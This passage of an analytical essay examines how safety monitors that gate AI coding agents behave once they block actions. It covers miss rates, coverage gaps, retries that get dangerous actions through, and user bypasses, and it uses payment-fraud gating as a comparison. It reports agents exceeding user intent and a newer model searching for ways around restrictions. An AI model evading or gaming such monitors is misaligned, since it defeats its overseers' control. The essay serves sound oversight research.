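The monitor has also changed since March. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that outside testing helped the company lower the miss rate on a synthetic attack set from 12% to 7%. The announcement gives no new false-positive rate, so the 0.4% is for an earlier version of the classifier than most users now have.

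### How Auto-review decides

Codex normally works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and blocks network access. To act outside those limits, it has to request approval, and Auto-review sends the request to a separate agent instead of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the result with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Codex took 9,280 inside the sandbox without review. The reviewer checked the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

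OpenAI reports two approval rates with different denominators. The reviewer approves 99.1% of the requests it sees, or 99.93% if actions inside the sandbox also count as approved. The denial rate is therefore 0.9% or 0.07%. Neither is directly comparable with auto mode's 0.4%, because Claude Code and Codex send different actions for review.

The 99.1% also measures agreement with users. Trębacz and colleagues took requests that users had approved in March 2026, the month before the release, and measured what share the reviewer would approve. If all of those requests were harmless, the false-positive rate was 0.9%. But users approve nearly every prompt, often out of habit, so some of the reviewer's denials may have been correct. The sample has the same limitation as a logging-mode record, because each request went ahead regardless of what the reviewer would have decided.

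Trębacz and colleagues tested safety on synthetic test sets because real internal traffic contains few dangerous actions. The reviewer denied 90.3% of actions in which an agent overstepped what the user wanted. In prompt-injection tests, where planted text is meant to divert the agent, it denied 99.3% of the cases that involved running remote code, exposing secrets or uploading data. Including destructive deletions and data tampering lowers the rate to 90.2%, though the researchers consider most of the extra misses too minor to block.

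In a monitoring benchmark, Auto-review would have rejected at least one action in 96.1% of harmful runs. The test didn't block any actions, and it counted a rejected action whether it came before or after the harm. Auto-review would therefore have made at most 96.1% of these runs safe, and the share could be much lower.

Trębacz and colleagues write that an agent trained to complete tasks is under pressure to treat an approval boundary as "just another obstacle to overcome". They use a separate reviewer partly for this reason, and OpenAI watches for agents that try to game the reviewer.

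According to OpenAI's developer documentation, *Auto-review*, an agent whose action is denied receives the reason and an instruction not to pursue the same outcome by another route. It can continue only with a materially safer alternative, and otherwise must stop and ask. Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews.

The user can also approve a denied action for one retry, which the reviewer checks with the user's approval in view. A record of these overrides would be a useful list of likely false positives. OpenAI tracks them, but Trębacz and colleagues don't report their number.

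Blocking probably changes the input to OpenAI's Auto-review more than the input to the classifier in Anthropic's auto mode. Auto-review sees the results of the agent's earlier actions, which likely include earlier denials. Auto mode returns denials to the agent as action results, but Anthropic removes these results before the classifier reads the transcript. Auto-review could therefore give an identical retry a different verdict from the first attempt.

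### Evidence from live use

Anthropic has published one comparison of harm in real sessions with manual approval and with auto mode. It covers sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that allow Anthropic to use their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested it. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand and in 2.4% of those in auto mode.

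These are percentages of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report what share of all sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode. If they flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto mode sessions, the published percentages would mean about six seriously harmful sessions in manual mode and seven in auto mode, so auto mode would be slightly worse. If they flagged 100 of 10,000 in each mode, auto mode would be much better, with about two seriously harmful sessions instead of six.

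The flagging rates could easily differ. A session might be flagged for an alarming action that auto mode had blocked, which would add harmless sessions to auto mode's total and lower its percentage. Auto mode also lets agents work longer without interruption, which gives each session more chances to be flagged.

Users also chose their own mode, and some choose manual approval for their most dangerous work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who uses auto mode for most tasks but checks each action by hand when working on live infrastructure. Serious harm is much more likely in such sessions, whatever the monitor does. If many users do the same, the comparison makes auto mode look better than it is.

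The large gap is still some evidence that auto mode doesn't let through far more serious harm than users do. It doesn't show whether the March error rates held up, which would require comparing auto mode's forecast with its own results.

Gusto's developer-tools team also found at least one auto mode denial in roughly 10% of session transcripts since mid-May. Vorwerck presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't hold up legitimate tasks, but false positives alone could produce the same figure. If the classifier checks 25 actions in a harmless session, and each has an independent 0.4% chance of being wrongly refused, the chance of at least one refusal is 1 − 0.996^25, or about 9.5%.

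Gusto's 10% can't be converted into a false-positive rate, because the number of checked actions is missing and nobody has reported which denials were correct. It therefore doesn't show whether most of the refusals were wrong. At Anthropic's false-positive rate, with ten checked actions per session, false refusals would affect about 4% of sessions, and most of the 10% would need another explanation. With 50, they would affect about 18%, more than Gusto observed, so Gusto's false-positive rate would have to be lower than Anthropic's or its false refusals would have to cluster in fewer sessions.

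Some refusals were clearly right. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and auto mode blocked Claude when it tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the account. The engineer at Gusto also found the refusals he had encountered reasonable. These cases show that auto mode catches some real mistakes, but not how often, because they were selected for publication.

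### An agent tested with and without its gate

Anthropic also commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to run a live test of 72 prompt-injection scenarios, ten times each. The attacks targeted OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex. In Full Access mode, which has no sandbox or reviewer, 19.03% of attacks succeeded (137 of 720). With Auto-review on, 5.83% succeeded (42 of 720), a reduction of about 69%.

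That figure isn't comparable to the 99.3% catch rate on OpenAI's synthetic injection cases, although it looks much worse. The attacks were different, and the agents used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built, without the safeguards in OpenAI's own. A catch rate covers only actions that reach the reviewer, while a successful attack may never have triggered a review. The reduction also includes the effect of the sandbox. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic, its competitor, published the results.

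None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models with auto mode on, but an average of only 0.09% had succeeded with no gate. The test is therefore good evidence that the models resist injection, but it provides almost no evidence about auto mode.

### The missing comparison

The direct way to test whether a monitor's logging-mode error rates hold once it starts blocking is to compare the same version before and after the switch. No such comparison seems to have been published. Anthropic's two accounts of auto mode don't include one, and neither does the report by Trębacz and colleagues.

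| Published figure | Result | Was the monitor blocking? |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, false positives on employee actions | 0.4% | Not reported; Anthropic scored recorded actions |
| Auto mode, misses on real dangerous actions | 17% | No |
| Auto mode, misses on synthetic data thefts | 5.7% | No |
| Auto-review, approval of requests that users approved | 99.1% | No |
| Auto-review, catch rates on synthetic sets | 90.3% to 99.3% | No |
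| Auto-review, denials in internal use | 7 of 720 | Yes |
| Auto mode, flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 2.4% | Yes |
| Auto mode, Gusto sessions with a denial | About 10% | Yes |

The figures from live blocking are counts of refusals or harmful sessions. Calculating error rates would also require knowing which refusals were correct and how many dangerous actions got through.

Auto-review comes closest to a before-and-after comparison. The reviewer would have denied 0.9% of the requests that users approved in March, and it denied 1.0% of requests in the illustration from internal use. These may not be separate measurements, because Trębacz and colleagues present the illustration's 10,000 actions as an illustrative snapshot, and its round numbers may come from the same data as the March figure. If they are separate, the match suggests that blocking had little effect on how often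 the reviewer denies requests. Errors could still have changed, because an increase in wrong denials could offset a decrease in correct ones.

### From after-the-fact review to stopping agents

OpenAI also monitors the coding agents that its own staff use. This monitor began by reviewing what agents had already done, so it was closer to logging mode than Auto-review is. After OpenAI described it in March 2026, the trade publication SecurityBrief reported that it had reviewed tens of millions of agent runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, though many of those conversations were deliberate tests by OpenAI staff. No real conversation set off an alert at the highest severity level.

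The monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported. That is encouraging, but incidents employees notice are probably among the easiest to catch, so the overall catch rate could be much lower.

OpenAI said that a faster system could eventually check actions before they run. Such a gate would have to judge each action without seeing its result or what the agent did next, both of which a monitor can read when it reviews a finished run. For example, a command that deletes a folder looks much more suspicious if the agent then hides the deletion, but a gate would have to judge the command before that happened. An operator who planned to turn a monitor of finished runs into a gate would have to measure its error rates again on the shorter record, even if agents didn't react to blocking at all.

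Some agent activity at OpenAI never reached the company's monitor. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week review by one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations. The review covered the system up to July 21. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 99.2% of internal Codex traffic was eligible for monitoring, but that about 10% of the eligible traffic went unmonitored from May to July. OpenAI fixed that gap during the review.

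A monitor's error rates don't reflect coverage gaps like this. If the monitor caught 90% of the dangerous actions it checked, and dangerous actions were spread evenly over all Codex traffic, it would have caught about 80% of them overall. The share could be lower if dangerous actions were more common in the unmonitored traffic.

OpenAI has since built a monitor that reads the whole of a long agent session and can pause it until the user decides whether to continue. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the monitor, which the company built after a new long-running model took unwanted actions during internal use.

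To test this monitor, OpenAI reran a small set of past situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more misbehavior and that the actions they missed were of low severity, but it gives no rates. This is a better test than scoring the old records, because the model could respond to the safeguards. But as OpenAI acknowledges, the model may not misbehave the same way twice, and a rerun in which it behaves well provides no evidence about the catch rate. Known incidents also can't be used to estimate how often the monitor interrupts ordinary work. OpenAI made the first version deliberately conservative and has been tuning it to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

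OpenAI's main system still works by raising an alert and then stopping the agent. Under *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the system should issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a tool that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to step in. Later OpenAI reports are consistent with this approach. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of automated review followed by a human response, and *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, lists blocking safeguards alongside monitoring.

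Alert-then-stop works like a stopping gate with a delay. The flagged action goes ahead, so OpenAI can see what it did, and the agent doesn't get a refusal that it can respond to. A log collected without blocking can therefore predict the effect of this system fairly well, provided that it records when each harm occurred. The drawback is the harm done before the agent is stopped, since an agent that runs a command every 20 seconds would run 180 in an hour.

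### Are false positives cheap if the agent can recover?

Anthropic argues that auto mode's false positives are tolerable because a refusal doesn't end the session. The agent reconsiders and usually finds another way, so a mistake only leads to one retry. The arithmetic supports this for long sessions. If a session has 250 checked actions, each with an independent 0.4% chance of a false refusal, about 63% of harmless sessions would include at least one. A monitor that stopped the agent at the first refusal would end all of those sessions early, whereas one that let it retry would interrupt the average session once.

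The evidence on recovery also supports the argument, but it is limited. Anthropic gives no rate to support "usually". At OpenAI, the agent found an acceptable solution after more than half of denials, but that figure combines correct and mistaken denials. Recovery may be harder after a mistaken denial, because a reckless command often has a safer alternative, while a sensible one may have only worse alternatives or none. In Hashemi Rad and colleagues' tests, the stricter monitor lowered every assistant's average success rate on harmless tasks, even though it allowed retries.

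A failed recovery is also worse when no one is there to help. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro told Vorwerck about an agent that worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and produced three finished pieces of code. If a false refusal at 11 p.m. had left that agent waiting for an answer, the engineer would have lost most of the night's work.

Anthropic's own design suggests that false positives are more than a minor problem, since Anthropic accepted a higher miss rate to reduce them. The quick filter alone misses only 6.6% of the real dangerous actions, compared with 17% for the full classifier, which adds a reasoning stage. But the filter alone has a false-positive rate of 8.5%, and at that rate about 89% of harmless sessions with 25 checked actions would contain at least one false refusal.

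Letting the agent continue after a block also gives it more chances to get a dangerous action through. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, the agent would succeed within three attempts about 43% of the time. The true figure for auto mode is probably lower, because many of its misses came from misreading the user's consent. The classifier reads the same user messages on each attempt, so it is likely to refuse an action it has already refused once. Even so, in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, retry gates let through more harm than stopping gates would have.

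The effects of blocking can change with the agent even if the monitor stays the same. OpenAI reports that its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, while its newer long-running model often kept trying, sometimes by looking for a way around it. An operator who had measured the effects of refusals with the earlier models would have seen few retries and underestimated the additional refusals and risk from the new model.

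## How people respond when a safeguard gets in the way

People who use a monitored agent also react to refusals, usually because they want to get their work done. They may rephrase the request and try again, switch the monitor off or exempt some commands from it, approve flagged actions without reading them, or stop using the product. Each response changes either the actions the monitor checks or the labels an operator uses to evaluate it, so the measured error rates can change a lot even if the monitor doesn't.

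### Rephrasing and retrying

A person's repeated requests affect the false-positive rate per attempt the same way an agent's retries do. But a person, unlike an agent, can also give permission. Anthropic instructs auto mode's classifier to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. If the classifier stops an agent from deleting old branches of a project, the user can tell the agent to delete them, and the same command may then go through.

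Users could learn to give broad permission at the start of every task. The false-positive rate would fall, because the classifier would have less reason to block harmless actions. The catch rate would probably fall too, because dangerous actions would come with apparent consent, which the classifier already tends to misjudge.

Anthropic's auto mode classifier should never approve some actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside service. A user who wants one to go ahead has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. The monitor's log would then show a successful block even if the upload went ahead without the monitor.

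### Switching the safeguard off

Claude Code's older manual mode asks users before running most commands, but they can write rules that exempt certain commands. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written such a rule for shell commands by hand. About 5% allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed any command that starts an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can itself delete files or send data. If both figures are shares of all active command-line users, as their total suggests, almost everyone who wrote a rule allowed nearly anything.

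The share of users who had written a rule by hand was growing by about one percentage point a week. Among users, 62% had used the mode that bypasses all checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

Trębacz and colleagues report that a sizable minority of Codex users on OpenAI's staff let it run every command beginning with "python" outside its sandbox. One user's settings always allowed Codex to launch another copy of itself with the checks off.

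*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents harming users' files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. Because the reports cover only cases of harm, they don't show how often automatic approval is harmless.

If exemptions like these carried over to an automatic monitor, it would not check the actions they cover. Anthropic therefore sets aside the broadest ones when a user enters auto mode and keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter. Anthropic says its list of broad rules is incomplete.

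Exempting some commands from a monitor can raise its measured false-positive rate even though the user sees fewer interruptions. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 50 of 10,000 harmless commands, or 0.5%. If the user exempts 5,000 routine commands that accounted for only five of those flags, the monitor wrongly flags 45 of the remaining 5,000, or 0.9%.

Research on office security suggests why people do this. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed 17 employees of two large companies and found that compliance depended on its burdens and benefits to the individual. They argue that people comply up to a point, after which compliance declines. *Comply or die is dead* analyzed interviews with 126 employees and found that one reason for breaking security rules was that they conflicted with productive work. Interviews can't show how many people will work around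 a particular monitor. But if people's patience with monitors is limited in the same way, some users will tolerate false blocks for weeks before they opt out, and a short trial will miss those opt-outs.

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated code reviewer for which OpenAI accepted a lower catch rate in return for fewer false alarms, because a slow or noisy system "will be bypassed". A monitor with a lower catch rate can catch more dangerous actions overall if people bypass it less often. If dangerous actions are spread evenly across sessions, a monitor that runs in 70% of sessions and catches 95% of the dangerous actions in them catches 66.5% overall, while one that runs in 90% of sessions and catches 85% catches 76.5%.

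### Approving without reading

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts in Claude Code. In August it reported 97%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users approve prompts without thinking, but the approval rate alone is weak evidence of that because most commands are harmless. If one in 500 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8%. Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, but they can dislike a plan for many reasons unrelated to danger.

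Surveys give more direct evidence. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The share was similar among developers who carefully check most or all of the code an agent writes (61%) and among the rest (67%). It was higher among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70%) than among those who didn't (43%), and the gap remained after adjusting for how much and how long people had used agents. Knowing about the danger evidently doesn't make people read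 the approval prompts, although a survey can't show why developers who knew of a problem were more likely to skip close review.

People may also overestimate how attentive they are. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced defects that caused no visible failure. Participants often missed these defects while feeling highly confident, but they readily noticed faulty work when a check failed.

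### The study of 1,053 testers

To measure attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

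The testers refused six (5%) of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would therefore have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who clicks through prompts adds little as a second check, partly because people seem to miss the same commands as the classifier.

The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of the decline could come from differences between testers rather than fatigue, because testers who click quickly reach the fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic doesn't report whether the vendor assigned the number of earlier prompts at random.

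The testers in this study worked in an environment built for it, with no projects of their own to lose, and the dangerous commands never ran. People might read more closely if their own database were at risk. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and this could have made them more careful than usual.

The classifier's 89% catch rate is a logging-mode figure, since no agent received a refusal and tried something else. The commands were also designed to be clearly dangerous, which may be why the classifier did better than on Anthropic's real cases, where it caught 83%. The programmer Simon Willison, who agrees that constant approval prompts don't lead to safe behavior, points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through.

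*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which people did much better. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve or refuse every action refused these seven 59.6% of the time.

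Nothing was at stake in Yan's study either, so low stakes can't be the whole reason for the testers' 13.6%. Fatigue can't fully explain it either, since the testers missed most dangerous commands even early on. One difference is that Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount or recipient, while coding agents often show a command whose effect is hard to see. Such unclear prompts contributed to 31 of the file-damage reports. The two studies also used different people and kinds of action, so we can't tell from them how much clearer prompts would help.

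### When approvals become labels

Careless approval can distort the labels used to calculate a monitor's error rates, even though it doesn't change the monitor's verdicts. OpenAI, for example, used user approvals as labels when it tested Auto-review.

Suppose users receive 10,000 requests, 50 of them dangerous, and approve all of the harmless ones and 43 of the dangerous ones. A monitor with a false-positive rate of 0.5% and a catch rate of 90% would flag about 50 of the harmless requests and 39 of the 43 dangerous ones that users approved. If every approved request is counted as harmless, the monitor's false-positive rate appears to be 0.9% (89 of 9,993), but nearly half of those 89 flags are correct. Retraining the monitor on these approvals would teach it to allow dangerous requests that inattentive users approved. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as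 stable preferences, because the approvals may reflect fatigue.

Rejections are also poor labels for whether an action was dangerous. Wu and colleagues asked developers why they step in while an agent works, and 65% said it had misunderstood the task, while 34% said it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A team that counted every rejected action as dangerous would penalize its monitor for allowing harmless actions that the user didn't want.

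Hospitals have studied this problem extensively. Prescribing software warns clinicians when two drugs may interact. In most systems clinicians can override the warning, so these alerts are more like permission prompts than gates. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode 79.8% of the alerts. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 studies and found a rate of 90%, even after adjustments that substantially reduced the number of alerts.

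Many of these overrides are good decisions. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of primary care practices, found that clinicians accepted 40% of 24,849 alerts. Researchers reviewed 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode most often and judged 68.2% of them appropriate. If that share applied to all overrides, and every accepted alert was justified, then about 59% of the alerts were justified, more than the 40% acceptance rate suggests.

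However, no standard correction exists. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, reports that between 29.4% and 100% of overrides were appropriate. A high override rate also doesn't always mean that clinicians aren't paying attention. In *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, physicians overrode 65.3% of alerts even though they had to speak to a pharmacist and get a password first.

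### When the users with the most false blocks leave

When users opt out of a monitor, its false positives no longer include the ones they would have generated. Suppose a monitor covers 1,000 users, each of whom takes 1,000 harmless actions. It wrongly flags 0.2% of these actions for the 900 users who do ordinary work, and 3.2% for the 100 who do unusual work, such as managing servers. The ordinary users' agents attempt 900 dangerous actions in total, and the other users' agents attempt 600. The monitor catches 90% of the dangerous actions in each group.

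The table shows what happens if 60 of the 100 users with unusual work switch the monitor off, and if all 100 do.

| Invented figures | Nobody opts out | 60 opt out | 100 opt out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all actions the monitor checks | 100% | 94% | 90% |
| Measured false-positive rate | 0.50% | 0.33% | 0.20% |
| Measured catch rate | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Measured precision | 21% | 25% | 31% |
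| Share of all dangerous actions caught | 90% | 68% | 54% |

Every rate the team measures improves or stays the same, while the share of dangerous actions caught falls by up to 36 points. The team could avoid being misled by recalculating its logging-mode figures for only the users who stayed. For the 940 who remained after 60 left, the false-positive rate was already 0.33% in logging mode, so the monitor hasn't improved.

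The loss is so large because the users with the most false blocks also do the most dangerous work. If danger were spread evenly over all actions, the monitor would still catch about 85% after 60 users left. There is some evidence that risky work gets less scrutiny. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers of safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more than other developers did for six of seven action types. The Gusto engineer who leaves auto mode for live infrastructure is a counterexample, because he checks every action himself even though the monitor no longer covers that work.

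Coverage can also change as people gain experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users allow more autonomy. Coverage measured early may therefore overstate later coverage. Wu and colleagues note that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so automatic approval doesn't always mean nobody is watching.

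Leaving the product affects the measured rates in the same way as switching the monitor off. For example, a developer may go back to doing a task by hand, or a cardholder may switch to another bank's card after a payment is wrongly declined. The operator no longer sees what these people do, and any harm is recorded by someone else or not at all.

### Whether fewer interruptions bring people back

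A monitor that rarely interrupts could reverse this by encouraging people to leave unguarded modes. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. By April 2026, Auto-review accounted for most of the tokens (the units of text a model processes) that OpenAI's staff used in the Codex desktop app, and its share was growing. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

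Other accounts describe people choosing a monitor over no checks. Gusto adopted auto mode partly because repeated prompts were pushing its engineers toward bypassing permissions, and one of them told Vorwerck that he considers auto mode the better choice. But Anthropic selected these customers, and not all of them were choosing between a monitor and no checks. The self-driving company Nuro had considered bypass mode too dangerous to allow, so auto mode there mainly replaced manual approval.

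Similarly, OpenAI's figure doesn't show whether the new Auto-review users came from the unguarded Full Access mode or from manual approval. It also counts tokens, so a few people running long tasks could account for much of the growth.

Anthropic's change of default in August may have had little effect on people who were already bypassing checks. It didn't alter pinned defaults, and users who had chosen another default were asked at most once whether to switch. But Anthropic also stopped charging most individual and team users for the classifier's tokens, which removed one reason to avoid auto mode. It hasn't said how the share of sessions in bypass mode has changed since.

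Hospital research gives some support to the idea that people accept a safeguard that rarely stops them. The evidence concerns hard-stop alerts, which prevent a clinician from going ahead. A review quoted by TechTarget includes one study that attributed clinicians' acceptance of these alerts to how seldom they appeared.

However, showing people fewer prompts doesn't necessarily make them read the remaining ones more carefully. In a second group in Yan's experiment, a model allowed eight of the 18 actions automatically and asked about the other ten, including all seven that were excessive. Participants refused 53.9% of those seven, no better than the 59.6% among people who saw every prompt. A third group wrote their own standing rules and mostly chose to be asked, but then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about. Auto mode hands over to the user after repeated blocks,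 and operators shouldn't assume that the user will judge those cases well just because they are rare.

Automatic review could still prevent much more harm than inattentive approval, even if nobody returns from bypass mode. Suppose a quarter of sessions have no checks and people catch 14% of dangerous actions in the rest, or about 10% overall. Replacing those people with a classifier that catches 83% would raise the overall share to 62%, and it would reach 73% if half of the unchecked sessions also returned to review. If false blocks instead increased the unchecked share of sessions to 40%, the classifier would catch 50% overall. These figures assume that dangerous actions are spread evenly across sessions and that the classifier's 83% catch rate, measured on recorded actions, holds once it starts blocking.

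## Payment fraud: lost outcomes and fraud that moves elsewhere

Payment companies were blocking transactions based on fraud scores years before AI companies began blocking agents, and they have long dealt with two problems that make logging-mode figures unreliable. When a company blocks a payment, it never learns whether the payment was fraudulent. Criminals whose payments are blocked may also move their fraud somewhere the monitor doesn't cover.

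### Stripe's second model

Stripe, which handles online payments for other businesses, scores each payment for the risk that the cardholder will later dispute it as fraud. In a 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat describes how the company trained a model on payments from January to September 2013 and tested it on payments from October. Stripe left out November and December because cardholders can take weeks to notice a fraudulent charge. The test results looked good, so Stripe put the model into production and blocked every payment with a score above 50.

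A year later, Stripe trained a new model on data from 2014, using the same features, algorithm and amount of data. It did much worse in testing than the first model, and then did badly in production too.

Performance changed mainly because the first model had been blocking payments all year. Much of the fraud it could recognize never went through and so never got a label, and Stripe had trained and tested the second model on what was left. Manapat agrees that fraudsters adapt, but says that this is "not the reason for such a dramatic change in performance".

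This effect can be very large even if fraudsters don't change their behavior. If Stripe had tested an exact copy of the first model on the payments that the first model allowed, the copy would have caught no fraud, because every payment it would have flagged was missing from the data.

Retraining on data collected while a model is blocking payments can also make the next model worse at detecting fraud. Suppose the first model blocked nearly all payments from anonymous proxy servers, except those from long-standing customers. In the next year's data, almost every proxy payment would be legitimate, and a new model could learn that proxies are safe. In an earlier talk with the same title, Manapat warned that new models become biased toward the fraud the old one missed. His colleague Senthil Nathan says in *Train, Evaluate, Repeat* that new models would "forget" how to detect the fraud that Stripe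 was already blocking.

Manapat gives no figures that separate this effect from adaptation, so we have only his judgment as an insider. Payments do change over time. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues studied more than 75 million online card payments and found that a model trained on the latest week did better than one trained on payments about a week older. But honest customers' habits change too, and we can't infer from a week's drift how much fraudsters had adapted to Stripe's gate in a year.

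### Letting one payment in twenty through

Stripe's remedy was to let through a small random share of the flagged payments and see which ones cardholders disputed. Manapat illustrates this with invented numbers, in which Stripe lets through 5% of payments that score above 50.

| Manapat's invented figures | Score below 50 | Score above 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Payments allowed, so the outcome is known | 900,000 | 5,000 |
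| Fraud among the allowed payments | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Estimated fraud among all payments | 10,000 | 80,000 |

Of the 5,000 flagged payments that went through, 4,000 were fraudulent, so precision is 0.8. Each of these payments represents 20 flagged ones, so an estimated 80,000 payments above the threshold were fraudulent. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments scored below it, so the model's catch rate is 80,000 out of 90,000, or 0.89.

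Letting through a sample of 5,000 flagged payments raises the number of frauds that go through from 10,000 to 14,000, an increase of 40%. The sample gives a 95% interval for precision of about 79% to 81%. If Stripe let through only 100 flagged payments, it would allow about 80 extra frauds, and the interval would widen to roughly 72% to 88%. Stripe would still know the catch rate to within about one percentage point, because it already knows how much fraud it missed.

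Stripe also uses the 5% sample to train and test its next model. Each flagged payment that went through gets a weight of 20, and every other allowed payment gets a weight of one. Each weight is one divided by the payment's chance of going through, a method called inverse-probability weighting.

### Spending the fraud budget where it helps

Letting through the same 5% of payments at every score above the threshold is wasteful. A payment that scores 100 is almost certainly fraud, so letting it through costs money and teaches Stripe little. Stripe learns more from a payment that scores 51, because it is much less certain to be fraud. Stripe therefore lets through a larger share of payments just above the threshold and a smaller share as the score rises, down to perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 at the top. Manapat compares this to a risk team that deliberately allows $10,000 of fraud a month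 and wants to learn as much as possible from it.

The weights now differ from payment to payment. Manapat works through a tiny example with four allowed payments:

| Score | Chance of going through | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 1 | Honest |
| 45 | 100% | 1 | Fraud |
| Between 50 and 62 | 25% | 4 | Honest |
| 65 | 20% | 5 | Fraud |

At a threshold of 50, the flagged payments have a total weight of nine. Fraud accounts for five of that, so precision is 5/9, or 0.56. The weight of all fraud is six, so the catch rate is 5/6, or 0.83. If Stripe raised the threshold to 62, it would stop flagging the honest payment with a weight of four. Precision would rise to 1, and the catch rate would stay at 0.83.

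An operator can't do that second calculation from an ordinary blocking log, because the log has no outcomes for payments that scored between 50 and 62. The pass-through sample includes those outcomes, so the operator can use it to test a looser gate as well as a stricter one. The operator can also test any number of new models on the same sample, whereas a live trial that splits traffic between two models compares only those two.

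Large weights make the estimates unstable. When Stripe tracked precision and catch rate over a rolling 90-day window, the figures jumped around because single payments with very large weights entered or left the window. If a payment had a one in 10,000 chance of going through and turned out to be honest, it would add 10,000 to the estimated number of false blocks. In Manapat's larger example, this would cut precision from 80% to about 73%. Operators can see how unstable an estimate is by bootstrapping, which means recalculating it on many random resamples of the data.

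The calculation also assumes that payments are independent, and Manapat doubts that they are. A fraudster whose card is declined may try it ten times in a row. If each attempt had a separate 5% chance of going through, about 40% of these fraudsters would succeed at least once. Manapat's solution is to choose randomly once per checkout session whether to allow or block every attempt in it. An AI agent's retries would need the same treatment, with one random choice per intended action.

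Manapat describes the aim as estimating what would happen with no blocking at all. The method doesn't quite do this, because it recovers only the outcomes of payments that people attempted while the gate was on. It misses fraudsters who gave up or went elsewhere, and it includes repeated attempts by those who stayed. It still suits an operator who wants to know how the gate is performing now. Comparing the result with the old logging-mode figures would show how much the error rates had changed.

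Businesses that write their own blocking rules don't necessarily get this help. Stripe tests a proposed rule against a business's past payments. But if the rule would allow payments that the business used to block, Stripe warns in its documentation that there is "no way of knowing" which of them would have been fraudulent, and advises reading through them.

### Guessing the missing outcomes

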